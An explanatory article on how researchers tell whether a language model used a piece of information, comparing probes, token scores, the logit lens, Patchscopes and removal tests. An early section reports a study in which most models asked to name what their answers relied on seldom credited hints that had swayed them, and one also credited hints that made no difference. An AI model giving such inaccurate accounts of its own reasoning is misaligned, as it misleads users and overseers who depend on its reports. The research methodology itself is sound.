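# How to tell whether a language model has used a piece of information: internal probes, token scores and generated answers

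## What it means for a model to use information

A large language model is a program that continues a text by computing how probable each possible next word is, picking one, and repeating. What it writes can depend on information from the prompt (the text that a user or an application supplies), the training data, or an earlier step of the model's own reasoning. The answer seldom reveals which of these mattered. If a model names the right capital city, it may have taken the name from a document in the prompt, or it may have produced the same name without the document. To find out, researchers examine the numbers inside the model, the scores it gives to particular words, or the answers it writes. These kinds of evidence often lead to different conclusions.

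In the behavioural sense, which researchers can test most directly, a model uses a piece of information if changing or removing it changes the model's output. This definition implies nothing about understanding or intent. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) apply a definition of this kind. They ask a model a question with a suggested answer, then ask again without the suggestion. The suggestion counts as influential if the model gives the suggested answer when the suggestion is present and rarely gives it otherwise. A suggestion that reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway therefore counts as having no influence, whatever its effect inside the model.

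Readers need to know whether a model used a hint to judge how much its answer tells them. Suppose a user writes "I think it was 1912" and the model answers 1912. If the model would have named that year without the hint, its answer lends the user's guess some independent support. If it named the year only because of the hint, the user has learned nothing. The user can't distinguish these cases from the answer alone, and the model's own account of what it relied on is a poor guide. When Zhou and colleagues instructed eleven frontier models to name whatever their answer relied on, nine credited suggestions that had influenced their answers in only 1–31% of cases. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of such suggestions, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

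Retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches for documents and places them in the prompt before the model answers, raises the same question. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that this design helps only if the search finds something useful and the model then uses it. They assembled 5,490 pairs of real claims and evidence, mostly from web searches, and about half of the retrieved passages took no clear stance or contained too little information to settle the claim. Earlier studies they review found that some models ignored evidence and others lost accuracy when the prompt contained irrelevant text. An operator who knows only that an answer was correct cannot tell whether a different document would have led to a different answer.

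### From prompt to text

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The tokens then pass through a stack of layers. At each layer the model computes a vector, that is, a list of numbers, for each token. This vector is the token's hidden state at that layer, and in the left-to-right models that dominate current practice it can reflect that token and everything before it. At the top of the stack, an output layer converts the hidden state of the last token into one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

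pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponentials make every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to 1. The relative probability of two tokens depends only on the difference between their logits. A token whose logit exceeds another's by 3 is about twenty times as probable, whatever the two logits are.

A decoding method then selects one token. In an example from the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it would choose "all". Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it would choose "the" in about a third of runs. With either method, the model adds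 the chosen token to the text and computes a new distribution from the longer text, so each choice affects the probabilities of all later tokens. After "all", for example, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. A continuation is the text that a model generates in this way after a prompt or a partial answer.

Researchers usually describe a token's standing at one step by its rank or its log-probability. Token rank is its place when all possible next tokens stand in order of score, with rank 1 the highest. Log-probability is the natural logarithm of its probability: 0 for a certain token, −0.69 for an even chance, and further below zero the less likely the token is. Logarithms are convenient because the log-probability of a whole string is the sum of the values for its tokens, each computed with the prompt and the earlier tokens of the string in place:

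log P(y | x) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) sets out this calculation and warns that the raw sum tends to favour short answers, because each additional token adds another negative term. Token scores also determine the output under greedy decoding, which produces a given string only if every token in it ranks first at its position. If even one token ranks second, the model produces a different string.

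An outsider can't always see all of these quantities. Reading hidden states requires a copy of the model, and Biderman and colleagues note that many commercial interfaces also withhold log-probabilities, which leaves only the generated text.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

A statement that a model "used" some fact may rest on any of the following findings:

- The hidden states encode the information, meaning that a researcher can recover it from them.
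- The information raises the score of a target token, the word or word-piece that the researcher takes as its sign.
- The information changes the output.
- The information appears in the answer.

Only a changed output amounts to use in the behavioural sense. The others are neighbours of it, and there is a mathematical reason to expect gaps between them. The model computes its logits from the last hidden state and its top choice from the logits, so information can drop out at each step and cannot come back. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) puts this as an inequality:

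H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ)

Z is the correct answer, R is the final hidden state, S is the logits of the candidate answers, and Ẑ is the candidate with the highest logit. H measures how much uncertainty about Z remains for an ideal reader who sees only the quantity after the bar.

Information can be present in a hidden state even when the model answers wrongly. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave models prompts that assigned one word to KEY1 and, after some filler, another word to KEY2, and then asked for KEY1. The models often returned the wrong word. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a piece of information from hidden states, on such errors by Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. With 256 tokens of filler, the probe recovered the right word 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance. *Learning to Read Out*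 (2026) offers a geometric explanation for such gaps. The model's output layer can compare two words only along one direction in the hidden state, fixed by its weights, and the information may lie along a different direction, which a probe can learn from labelled examples. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats a probe's success as evidence that information is available, and leaves open whether that information has any causal role.

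A higher score may also leave the output unchanged. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* gives a deliberately extreme example in which a model always chooses class zero, while its second logit varies in a way that exactly determines the correct answer. Someone reading the logits could identify the correct answer every time, even though the model's choice never changes.

*Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) measured this kind of divergence on a single set of items. The test uses sentences such as "John promised Mary to leave", where John is the one who leaves although Mary is the nearer name. Asked a question about such sentences, the smallest instruction-tuned Qwen3 model scored the right name above the wrong one only 25% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Applying the model's output layer directly to its hidden states, a technique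 called the logit lens, put the right name ahead in 66.7% of cases. A probe reached 90.3%. The benchmark has only 48 items, and both internal figures come from the best-performing layer, which biases them upward. Even so, a researcher who used only one of the three measures would reach a very different conclusion about the model depending on which one it was.

Information can affect a model's output even when readers can't tell from the output that it did. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) deleted single words from a passage and recorded the next word the model preferred. In one case, the model favoured "complete" at 14.4%. When an earlier "and" was deleted, that figure fell to 8.5% and the model favoured "significant" instead, at 12.1%. Nobody who read "complete" would trace it back to a conjunction. Similarly, a hint that provokes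 a rebuttal changes what the model writes, even though the final answer differs from the one in the hint. The model has used such a hint under the broader definition, but Zhou and colleagues class it as non-influential because the model did not adopt the suggested answer.

The appearance of a piece of information in a model's answer does not establish that the answer depends on it. In *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels*, Lorup (2026) studied a model that plays two roles, a proposer and a verifier, each with private reasoning. In one version, a mask prevented the verifier from reading the proposer's private text, yet a count of shared short phrases indicated 84% leakage. Most of the overlap came from both roles deriving the same equations and facts from the same problem. Lorup also planted random strings and absurd claims in the private text.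 The other role repeated them 0% of the time, even in the version where it could see them, so the absence of information from an answer is also weak evidence that the model did not use it.

Information can affect a model's output even when a probe fails to find it, so the four findings are not steps that must be passed in order. The inequality above rules this out only when an ideal reader of the final hidden state would also find nothing, and actual probes are less capable. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a study by Nadaf that used function vectors, patterns of internal activity that can trigger a task when researchers add them to a model's hidden states. In 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, these vectors steered the output although a two-layer probe and two versions of the logit lens had all failed to find the answer. A negative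 result therefore shows mainly that the particular probe did not find the information.

### A worked example: the parcel for Lyon

The following case is invented, and simpler than most real ones. A prompt contains a notice that an office has moved to Lyon, and then the question of where to send a parcel. A researcher wants to know whether the model uses the notice and takes "Lyon" as the target token. At the first token of the answer, the leading candidates are these:

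| Token | Probability | Log-probability | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.62 | −0.48 | 1 |
| You | 0.20 | −1.61 | 2 |
| To | 0.10 | −2.30 | 3 |
| Lyon | 0.03 | −3.51 | 4 |
| Paris | 0.01 | −4.61 | 5 |

Thousands of other tokens share the remaining 0.04. "Lyon" has rank 4, so it passes a test that accepts the top five tokens but not one that requires the top rank. But if the answer begins "The parcel should go to", the probability that the next token is "Lyon" is 0.90. The researcher also samples twenty complete answers with the notice in the prompt and twenty without it. "Lyon" appears in eighteen of the answers with the notice and in one of those without it.

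These figures do not conflict, because they describe different events. The value 0.03 is the probability that the answer begins with "Lyon". Most natural replies begin with "The" or "You" and reach the city several words later, so we should expect a low value at the start even when the model is about to name Lyon. The value 0.90 is the probability of "Lyon" once a particular sentence has reached "go to". Eighteen in twenty is an estimate of how often the city appears anywhere in a complete answer. Only the comparison with the second set of answers is evidence of whether the model's answers depend on the notice, because a model that already connected this office with Lyon could give the city 0.90 without the notice in the prompt.

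The position problem is deciding where to read a score. Every score belongs to one readout position, which is a particular token and, for measures taken inside the model, a particular layer. The same word can look negligible at one position and nearly certain at another. For example, after a question from Jurafsky and Martin, "Who wrote the book 'The Origin of Species'?", and the cue "A:", the likely next token is "Charles". "Darwin" becomes the most likely token only after "Charles" has been added. Anyone who looked for "Darwin" directly after the cue could wrongly conclude that the model had no answer.

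The drawback of moving the readout to a better position is that someone must choose the words that come before it. If the researcher types "The parcel should go to", a destination is already the natural continuation, and the model might never have written that opening itself. It might instead have replied "Send it to our new premises", which depends on the notice but doesn't contain the target token. One idea can be worded in many ways, which Biderman and colleagues call the Key Problem of evaluating language models. This also affects the twenty sampled answers, since the two that lack "Lyon" may have relied on the notice but worded it differently.

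The threshold problem is where to set the cutoff that turns a score, a rank or a count into the verdict "used" or "not used". Nothing in the model determines the cutoff, so researchers have to choose it, and published choices differ even for similar quantities. Jiang and colleagues examined prompt words whose removal shifted the average log-probability of a response by at least 0.1 nats (units of the natural logarithm) per token. In his larger experiments, Lorup counted shifts above 0.05. A shift of 0.07 would pass Lorup's cutoff but not Jiang's. Counts of answers need a cutoff as well. To test whether a suggestion influenced a model, Zhou and colleagues draw four answers without it. They call the suggestion influential if at most one answer matches it and non-influential if three or four do, and they leave the case unscored if two do.

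In the Lyon example the two problems interact, because a cutoff that works at one position may be useless a few tokens earlier. At the first token, a researcher can make "Lyon" pass by relaxing the test from the top rank to the top five, but then "Paris", which the notice does not mention, also passes. After "The parcel should go to", "Lyon" passes at any cutoff up to 0.90, so the choice between a strict and a lenient rule hardly matters.

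## Classifiers trained on hidden states

A probe reads a hidden state directly, so in the Lyon example it wouldn't matter whether the model's reply begins with "The" or "You". The researcher must still decide which token and layer to read and what accuracy counts as success. Probes also learn from labelled examples, so some of their success may come from that training rather than from anything the model has computed.

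### Building and testing a probe

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* uses a typical design. Each prompt assigns one-word tasks to several names, adds distracting text, and ends with a question such as "The task for lock is:". The researchers draw new pairs for every prompt, so the name alone gives no clue to the answer. They run the model on many such prompts, record the hidden state of the final token at one layer, and label each recording with the correct task. They then train a logistic regression, which gives each possible task i a score based on the hidden state h:

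zᵢ = wᵢ·h + bᵢ

Each score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities, as it does with logits, and training adjusts the weights w and b until the correct tasks receive high probabilities. The language model's own weights stay fixed.

The researchers then test the probe on prompts it has not seen. A hidden state often contains thousands of numbers, so a classifier can fit a few hundred training examples by coincidence, and its accuracy on those examples means little. If researchers try every layer on the test prompts and report the best score, that score is partly luck. The study left out one of its older plots for this reason. Results can also depend heavily on the layer. The 74% that Karim and colleagues reported came from the final layer. At a middle layer, their probe recovered the right word in only 8% of the model's errors, and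 at the input to the first layer it did no better than chance.

### Control tasks

A probe's good accuracy on new prompts doesn't show that the model computed the property being predicted. Suppose a researcher assigns a random colour to each word in the dictionary and trains a probe to predict the colour of the current word. No language model represents these colours. But the hidden state usually reveals which word the model is reading, so a powerful probe can memorise each word's colour and score well on new sentences that contain the same words.

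Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to check whether a probe's accuracy comes from information in the hidden states or from the probe's own ability to learn the labels. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels and subtracts its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. The difference is called the probe's selectivity. If the probe does almost as well on arbitrary labels as on real ones, its accuracy mostly reflects its own capacity to learn. Many researchers use linear probes because they have less capacity to memorise labels.

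A selective probe may still be detecting something other than the property it was trained to predict. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, give the example of grammatical category. Many words occur almost exclusively as one part of speech, so a probe can predict "noun" or "verb" from the identity of the word, even if the model does not represent grammatical categories separately. The researchers instead reconstruct the hidden state from a list of known features, remove one feature, and measure how much worse the reconstruction becomes. In their tests, grammatical and lexical features each contributed independently. The method controls for overlap between features, but the researchers stress that it remains observational and can't establish what role a feature plays in the model's computation.

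### Available and used information

Karim and colleagues offer a formal version of the distinction between encoded and used information. Let V be the correct value, H the hidden state at the readout position (in the earlier inequality, H stood for uncertainty), and Y the candidate answer with the highest logit. Then:

available information = I(V; H)

used information = I(V; Y)

routing efficiency η = I(V; Y) / I(V; H)

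The symbol I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero if Y and V are independent. If V is one of fifty equally likely words and Y determines V, the mutual information is ln 50, or about 3.9 nats.

The ratio cannot exceed 1 because the model computes Y from H, so Y cannot contain more information about V than H does. This rule is called the data-processing inequality, I(V; Y) ≤ I(V; H), and the earlier inequality also follows from it.

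Neither quantity is easy to measure. A probe's predictions also come from H, so the information they carry is a lower bound on what is available. For the model's choice, Karim and colleagues use Fano's inequality, which gives a lower bound from the error rate ε among M equally likely candidates:

I(V; Y) ≥ ln M − h(ε) − ε ln(M − 1)

Here h(ε) is the uncertainty about whether a given answer is right or wrong. In the experiment with 256 tokens of filler, the model's top candidate was correct 25.5% of the time, which implies that the model used at least 0.45 nats of information. The same formula gives 2.32 nats for the probe's 74%, but Karim and colleagues call this figure a proxy because they tested the probe only on the model's errors. The 0.45 nats is a lower bound, so it can't show that the model used little information. For example, a model that always replaced each correct word with its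 own fixed wrong word, such as "apple" with "banana", would never be right, yet its choices would carry all the information about V.

They describe the gap between the two quantities as information that is "present but not used". The example from *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, in which a model always picks class zero, shows why this phrase can mislead. Let Z be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let the hidden state equal Z, and let the logits for the two classes be 0 and Z − 2:

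| Z | Logit of class zero | Logit of class one | Top choice | Probability of class one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | zero | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | zero | 0.27 |

A probe on the hidden state is always right, while the model's top choice is right half the time. The available information is one bit and the used information is zero, so the ratio of used to available information is zero. The logits still contain all the information about Z, because the second logit is −2 or −1 depending on Z. The information is lost only when greedy decoding takes the maximum, so the gap between the two accuracies does not show that the model loses information on the way to its output layer. If the model sampled its output instead, the output would depend on Z, with class 1 chosen more than twice as often when Z is 1.

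A probe is trained on labelled examples, while the model's output is chosen by a fixed rule, "take the highest logit". The difference between their accuracies therefore doesn't measure lost information. The gap looks even larger when researchers test only on the model's errors, because the model's accuracy there is zero by definition.

A fairer comparison trains one classifier on the hidden states and another on the logits, as the researchers did with Pythia-1.4B, a small open model. On 193 errors by the fully trained version, the hidden-state classifier found the right answer 14.0% of the time and the logit classifier 18.1%. A statistical comparison of their predicted probabilities detected no advantage for the hidden state. With only twenty training examples per answer, the test could easily have missed a real difference, but a second experiment gave a similar result. Six models tracked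 a variable through Python programs. When they got the value wrong, a probe recovered it far more often than guessing would, but it did not outperform the model's own logits in any of the six.

### Removing what the probe found

To find out whether the model's behaviour depends on what a probe reads, researchers can remove it. Elazar and colleagues called this amnesic probing in 2021. The probe's weights identify certain directions in the hidden state. The researcher subtracts the part of the hidden state that lies along them and lets the model continue from the altered version:

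h′ = h − UUᵀh

To test whether a model uses the information a probe detects, researchers can remove the directions the probe reads from the hidden state h, replacing h with h − UUᵀh. The columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span what the probe reads. If the output changes, the model may have depended on that information. The usual control removes the same number of random directions, because any damage to a hidden state can change behaviour.

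Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, applied this test to a task whose structure they could compute exactly. They trained tiny two-layer models on strings of nested brackets such as "([{}])", with twenty or more bracket types. Closing brackets correctly depends on which unclosed bracket was opened most recently, called the top of the stack. The researchers looked for the top of the stack, the depth (the number of open brackets), and the distance between brackets in the nesting structure.

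Probes could decode the top of the stack, depth and distance, though not equally well. A probe identified the top of the stack every time. Predicted and true depth had a correlation of 0.67. For distance the correlation was only 0.35, and the predictions had a larger squared error than always guessing the average.

Removing the depth directions did not reduce accuracy in the harder versions of the task. Removing two distance directions also had no effect, although removing two random directions lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average. The researchers tested the top of the stack differently, by blocking attention from each closing bracket to its matching opener. Attention is the mechanism through which a model's computation at one token draws on earlier tokens. Blocking it lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 points, while blocking a random link lowered it by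 about one. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the models use only the top of the stack, although all three quantities can be decoded.

The paper's appendix complicates this conclusion. Removing the top-of-stack direction from the hidden state lowered accuracy far less than blocking attention did, even though the models plainly rely on that information. By the removal test alone, it would have looked nearly as irrelevant as depth. But removing the probe's directions from the vectors that the model uses to compute attention reduced attention to the correct bracket by 0.78 to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. So the directions that seemed unused did matter at another point in the computation.

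If removing the directions a classifier uses doesn't change the model's output, this shows only that the model doesn't need those directions at that layer and token. The same information may be stored elsewhere, or the model may have already used it. If the output does change, the cause may be the loss of other information, since those directions can also carry other information. The evidence that the model used the information is stronger if removing random directions has little effect and the output changes in the specific way expected from losing the information.

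In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) combined probing with removal to study how models respond when their prior beliefs compete with the prompt. They asked open models 80 yes-or-no questions whose evidence contradicts common sense, for example by stipulating that smoking prevents lung cancer. They had trained the probe only on questions where evidence and common sense agree, so a probe that had only learned to detect the common-sense answer would fail on these. The probe was right at least 96.9% of the time for every model, while the models' own answers were right only 35–52.5% of the time.

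The researchers then removed the directions that separate a question from its causally reversed version, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities still differed between the two. In one model, tested on 30 pairs of common-sense questions, the difference shrank by 96%, while removing random directions left it almost unchanged. This suggests that the model uses those directions to distinguish the two versions. But removing everything a linear classifier could read about the answer reduced the difference by only 22%, so the 96% reduction probably came from removing more than information about the answer. The test also used different questions from those on which the gap appeared. Pushing the hidden state along the direction barely changed the answers. Copying a whole hidden state from a matched question, a technique called activation patching, corrected 57% of 42 errors.

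There are two further reasons for caution about the gap itself. First, Ding and Zhang acknowledge that their labels partly overlapped with the format of the question. They built controlled questions to rule this out, but both the probe and the tested model's generated answers were right on all of them, so these questions support the probe without providing any examples of the gap. Second, the wording of the question matters a great deal. One Qwen model scored 0.26 on the contradictory items when asked an ordinary yes-or-no question and 0.99 when it had to choose between two arrows labelled A and B, so information that seemed unused in the first format determined the output in the second.

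### Choosing the token

Probes can give opposite impressions of a model depending on the token they read and the information they test for. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts that described objects in seven boxes, added instructions such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", and ended with "Box 1 contains the". At that final "the", probes on CodeLlama-13B could tell whether an object was in Box 1 with nearly 90% accuracy, against 50% by chance. Probes for the location of every object stayed below 30%, against about 12% by chance. The model seems to gather the information it needs about one box once the final sentence names that box. A researcher who tested only for the full arrangement would have concluded that the model barely tracks the boxes.

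Tang and colleagues also looked for a sign of removal within the instruction itself. Probes detected it at both "jar" and the box number, and were more accurate at the box number. But when they erased the signal at the box number, the model still left the jar out of its answer. Erasing it at "jar", in early layers, made the model list the jar again, even though probes were less accurate there.

This result led to a prediction that the researchers could test without altering the model. If the model marks an object as removed without recording which box it left, it should also treat the object as gone when told to remove it from the wrong box. The researchers wrote prompts in which a hat is in Box 3 and the instruction is to remove it from Box 0. CodeLlama-13B wrongly dropped the object in 84% of these cases, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49%. Because these errors occur in unmodified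 models, they are better evidence of use than the removal experiment alone.

Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, compared input and output tokens across three model families. The models answered "yes" or "no" to questions such as whether a short text was grammatical or plausible. Probes predicted the correct judgement from hidden states averaged over either the text or the model's answer. Across models, tasks and prompt formats, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the model's own accuracy was 0.62 at the answer tokens and −0.15 at the input tokens. For individual questions, the correlation was also higher at the answer tokens in all five tasks, though the difference was smaller. The figures ranged from 0.70 at the answer tokens and 0.29 at the input tokens on world knowledge to 0.22 and 0.15 on reasoning about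 other people's beliefs.

Some of this advantage may arise because a probe applied to the hidden state of a "yes" or "no" that the model has already written can partly recover the answer from that token. The probes at answer tokens agreed with the model's behaviour most closely in the earliest layers, where a hidden state still mostly reflects its own token, as this explanation would predict. Such a probe would track behaviour well but reveal little about what led to it.

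Waldis and colleagues also stopped all later tokens from attending to the instruction. The models' accuracy fell by 58 percentage points, but probe accuracy fell by only 0.8 points at the input tokens and 3.0 at the answer tokens. The researchers note that part of the drop in the models' accuracy may come from answers in the wrong format, since only an exact "yes" or "no" counted as correct. Even so, a monitor using these probes would have shown almost no change.

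### What accuracy counts as success

A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. In the experiments with names and tasks, there were 25 possible tasks, so blind guessing would be right 4% of the time. But each prompt mentioned only six of them, so a probe that had learned only which words appear in the prompt could guess among those six and be right 17% of the time. The final-layer probe for Pythia-1.4B reached about 38%, which is 9.6 times the first baseline and 2.3 times the second. Only the comparison with the second baseline helps show whether the hidden state links the right task to the right name.

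Another experiment from the same study supports opposite conclusions depending on the baseline. It tested whether probes could predict the final value of a variable from the hidden states of models given real Python code. For three of the four models, the probes passed a preset threshold of twice the accuracy of guessing from the whole list of values. But they were only 0.9 to 1.2 times as accurate as guessing among the values that appear in the prompt, which is consistent with having no information about the final value.

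Control labels can also raise the score a probe needs to beat. Ding and Zhang report that their probe beat one trained on shuffled labels by 0.30 to 0.36. Since the real probe scored at least 0.969, the shuffled-label probe must have scored roughly 0.6 to 0.7 on a task where guessing gives 0.5. A researcher who counted any score above 0.5 as a success would have accepted the shuffled-label probe too.

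A cutoff may also stop working when developers update the model. When one model was trained further on code, the accuracy of a probe fitted to the original version fell from 86% to 71%, while that of a probe refitted at each stage fell only to 79%. About half of the apparent decline came from the old probe fitting the new hidden states less well. Under a fixed threshold of 75%, the old probe's result would have changed from "encoded" to "not encoded", although a refitted probe could still recover the information.

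## Reading hidden states as words

Unlike a probe, the logit lens needs no training, because it reuses a classifier that every language model already contains, the output layer. A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020. The researcher takes the hidden state of a token at some inner layer l and passes it directly to the output layer, skipping the layers in between:

lens(hₗ) = softmax(W · norm(hₗ))

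Here W is the matrix that turns a hidden state into one logit per vocabulary token, and norm is the rescaling the model applies just before this step. The formula gives the model's actual next-token probabilities at the final layer, and at an inner layer it gives the probabilities the model would produce if the remaining layers were skipped.

The results are often readable because each layer adds its output to the vector it receives instead of replacing it. A direction that favours "France" in the final layer may therefore also favour it several layers earlier. This becomes less reliable the earlier the layer, and the top-ranked words in early layers are often meaningless.

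Researchers usually repeat the reading at every layer, and often at every token, recording the rank or probability of a target token. For example, if "France" rises from rank 9,000 to rank 3 in the middle layers but appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, they take this as a sign that the model has retrieved the concept.

Two-hop questions are the main test case. To complete "The capital of the country where X was born is", a person would first work out the country and then recall its capital. Each step is a hop, and the country is the bridge entity. A model may answer correctly without retrieving the country if it has learned a direct association between X and the capital. Since the country's name isn't in the text, researchers look for it in the hidden states.

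### Scoring an unwritten name

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, turned this idea into a score called ENTREC, short for entity recall. One of their prompts is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. The score is the log-probability that the logit lens gives to the first token of his name:

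ENTREC = log softmax(W · norm(hₗ)) at the first token of the bridge entity's name

They read it at the last token of the description "the singer of 'Superstition'", where the model has processed everything it needs to identify the singer. They also left out the output layer's bias term, a fixed amount added to each token's score, because it often reflects how common the token is.

The score covers only the first token of the name because the output layer scores one next token at a time. The probability of "Wonder" would depend on "Stevie" already being in the text, and it isn't. At the final layer, ENTREC is the log-probability that the name starts right after the description. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that using only the first token makes the score an approximation. For example, if the first token of "South Korea" is "South", the score can't distinguish the country from South Africa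 or from the ordinary word.

The value of ENTREC means little by itself. After "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition'", the natural next word is "is", so the singer's name may have a low probability even if the model has identified the singer. Yang and colleagues therefore compared each prompt with an altered version and checked which gave the singer's name a higher score. They replaced either the song, as in "the singer of 'Thriller'", or the relation, as in "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". If the description made no difference, the original prompt would give the higher score half the time.

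They ran the comparison on 45,595 prompts with LLaMA-2, a family of open models from 2023. In the smallest model, the original won 71% of the time against a different song and 63% against a different relation, each at the best layer. The largest model reached 78% and 76%. The comparison with a different relation is more informative because it keeps the song title the same. A title could raise the score of its singer's name whatever the sentence asks about the song, and changing the title removes that association along with the question.

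To validate the score, Yang and colleagues used sentences in which a name follows a description after a comma, as in "the singer of 'Superstition', Stevie Wonder". They altered the hidden state slightly in the direction that raises ENTREC, then checked whether the name became more likely after the comma. In most middle and late layers of the smallest model, this happened more often than chance would predict. The result shows that the score is connected to the model's ability to produce the name two tokens later. They call the evidence indirect, and it doesn't show that the model relies on the name when the sentence continues with "is".

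To answer that question, the researchers ran a separate experiment. They again raised ENTREC slightly, and measured whether the model's next-token probabilities for the two-hop prompt moved closer to those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They compared whole probability distributions because a model may have stored the wrong person as the mother and still use that information. The distributions moved closer in up to 64% of prompts for the smallest model and 61% for the largest, against 50% for a model with random weights. These percentages count every move closer equally, regardless of its size.

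The smallest model passed both tests on 46% of prompts with the changed song and 38% with the changed relation, against 25% by chance. Pass rates varied widely between types of prompt. For prompts that asked for the anthem of a country identified by its capital or president, all three models passed at least 66% of the time. The evidence that models retrieve the bridge entity is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they use it, and only retrieval clearly improved in larger models.

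### Letting the model describe a hidden state

The Patchscopes method (Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) produces text instead of a score for one token, so its output can be a name of any length. The researcher copies a hidden state from the original question into a different prompt and lets the model continue from there. In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran, Gottesman and colleagues used a prompt that lists Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, each with a short description, and ends with a placeholder "x". They replaced the hidden state of "x" with one taken from a question such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". If the model then wrote about John Lennon, they concluded that the hidden state encoded him.

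They took the hidden state from each layer of the original question, inserted it at every layer of the new prompt in turn, and sampled three continuations each time. Their rule for a match was generous: if any continuation named the entity, they counted the original layer as encoding it.

Before testing, they tried to remove questions that a model could answer by a shortcut, such as when it still gave "Yoko Ono" after they deleted either the song title or the words "the performer of". They then compared questions the model answered correctly with questions it got wrong despite answering each hop correctly on its own. The table gives the share of questions in which Patchscopes found the bridge entity at the end of the song title, and the final answer at the end of the prompt.

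| Model | Bridge found, answered correctly | Bridge found, answered wrongly | Answer found, answered correctly | Answer found, answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 56% | 41% | 73% | 47% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 49% | 48% | 71% | 33% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 46% | 46% | 74% | 40% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 63% | 57% | 86% | 50% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75% | 78% | 80% | 65% |
| Pythia 12B | 73% | 61% | 77% | 52% |

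In several of these models, Patchscopes found the bridge entity about as often when the model failed as when it succeeded, and in Pythia 6.9B it did so slightly more often when the model failed. Finding the final answer is a better sign of success, but Patchscopes also found it in a third to two-thirds of the questions that the model answered wrongly.

Biran and colleagues also report that Patchscopes can detect an entity in early layers where it is not among the logit lens's top tokens. They count this sensitivity as an advantage, arguing that information the model can extract in one prompt is probably available to it in another. For hidden states from later layers, almost all successes came when they inserted the state after the final layer, which is roughly the same as applying the logit lens.

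But this sensitivity makes a match harder to interpret. When an early hidden state is inserted at an early layer, the model processes it through many more layers before writing anything. A state that represents only "the performer of Imagine" might lead the model to work out "John Lennon" while processing the new prompt. The match would then show only that the model could identify him from that state, not that it had already done so.

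In another experiment in *Hopping Too Late*, Biran and colleagues gave a hidden state extra processing by taking it from a later layer, putting it back at the same token in an earlier layer, and letting the model continue with the original question. For 32% to 66% of the questions the model had answered wrongly, at least one choice of layers and token position produced the right answer. The researchers suggest that the model had identified the bridge entity too late, after the layers that could have used it. These figures again depend on the best of many attempts, since a 32-layer model has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer. The researchers don't claim that anyone could know in advance which pair to use.

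### How many matches chance would produce

Searching every layer and token makes accidental matches likely. Suppose a vocabulary contains 50,000 tokens, and a researcher counts a concept as retrieved if its token enters the top ten anywhere. In a single list, a token placed at random has a probability of 10 in 50,000, or 0.02%. A model with 32 layers and a question of 20 tokens produce 640 lists. If the lists were independent and all tokens equally likely, the probability of at least one match would be:

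1 − (1 − 10/50,000)⁶⁴⁰ ≈ 0.12

About one irrelevant word in eight would pass. The result depends heavily on the rule:

| Rule | Probability that a random token passes |
|---|---|
| Top 10, at one layer and token chosen in advance | 0.02% |
| Top 1, at any of 640 layer-token combinations | 1.3% |
| Top 10, at any of 640 combinations | 12% |
| Top 10, any of 640 combinations, any of five accepted words | 47% |
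| Top 100, at any of 640 combinations | 72% |

Accepting several words means the search can find a concept when it appears as a synonym, a translation or a capitalised form. But with five acceptable words, the search succeeds by chance nearly half the time.

The same reasoning applies to Patchscopes. With 32 layers to copy from, 32 layers to insert into and three continuations for each pair, one token position yields 3,072 continuations per question. If each continuation had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of naming the right entity by accident, about 26% of questions would still have at least one match.

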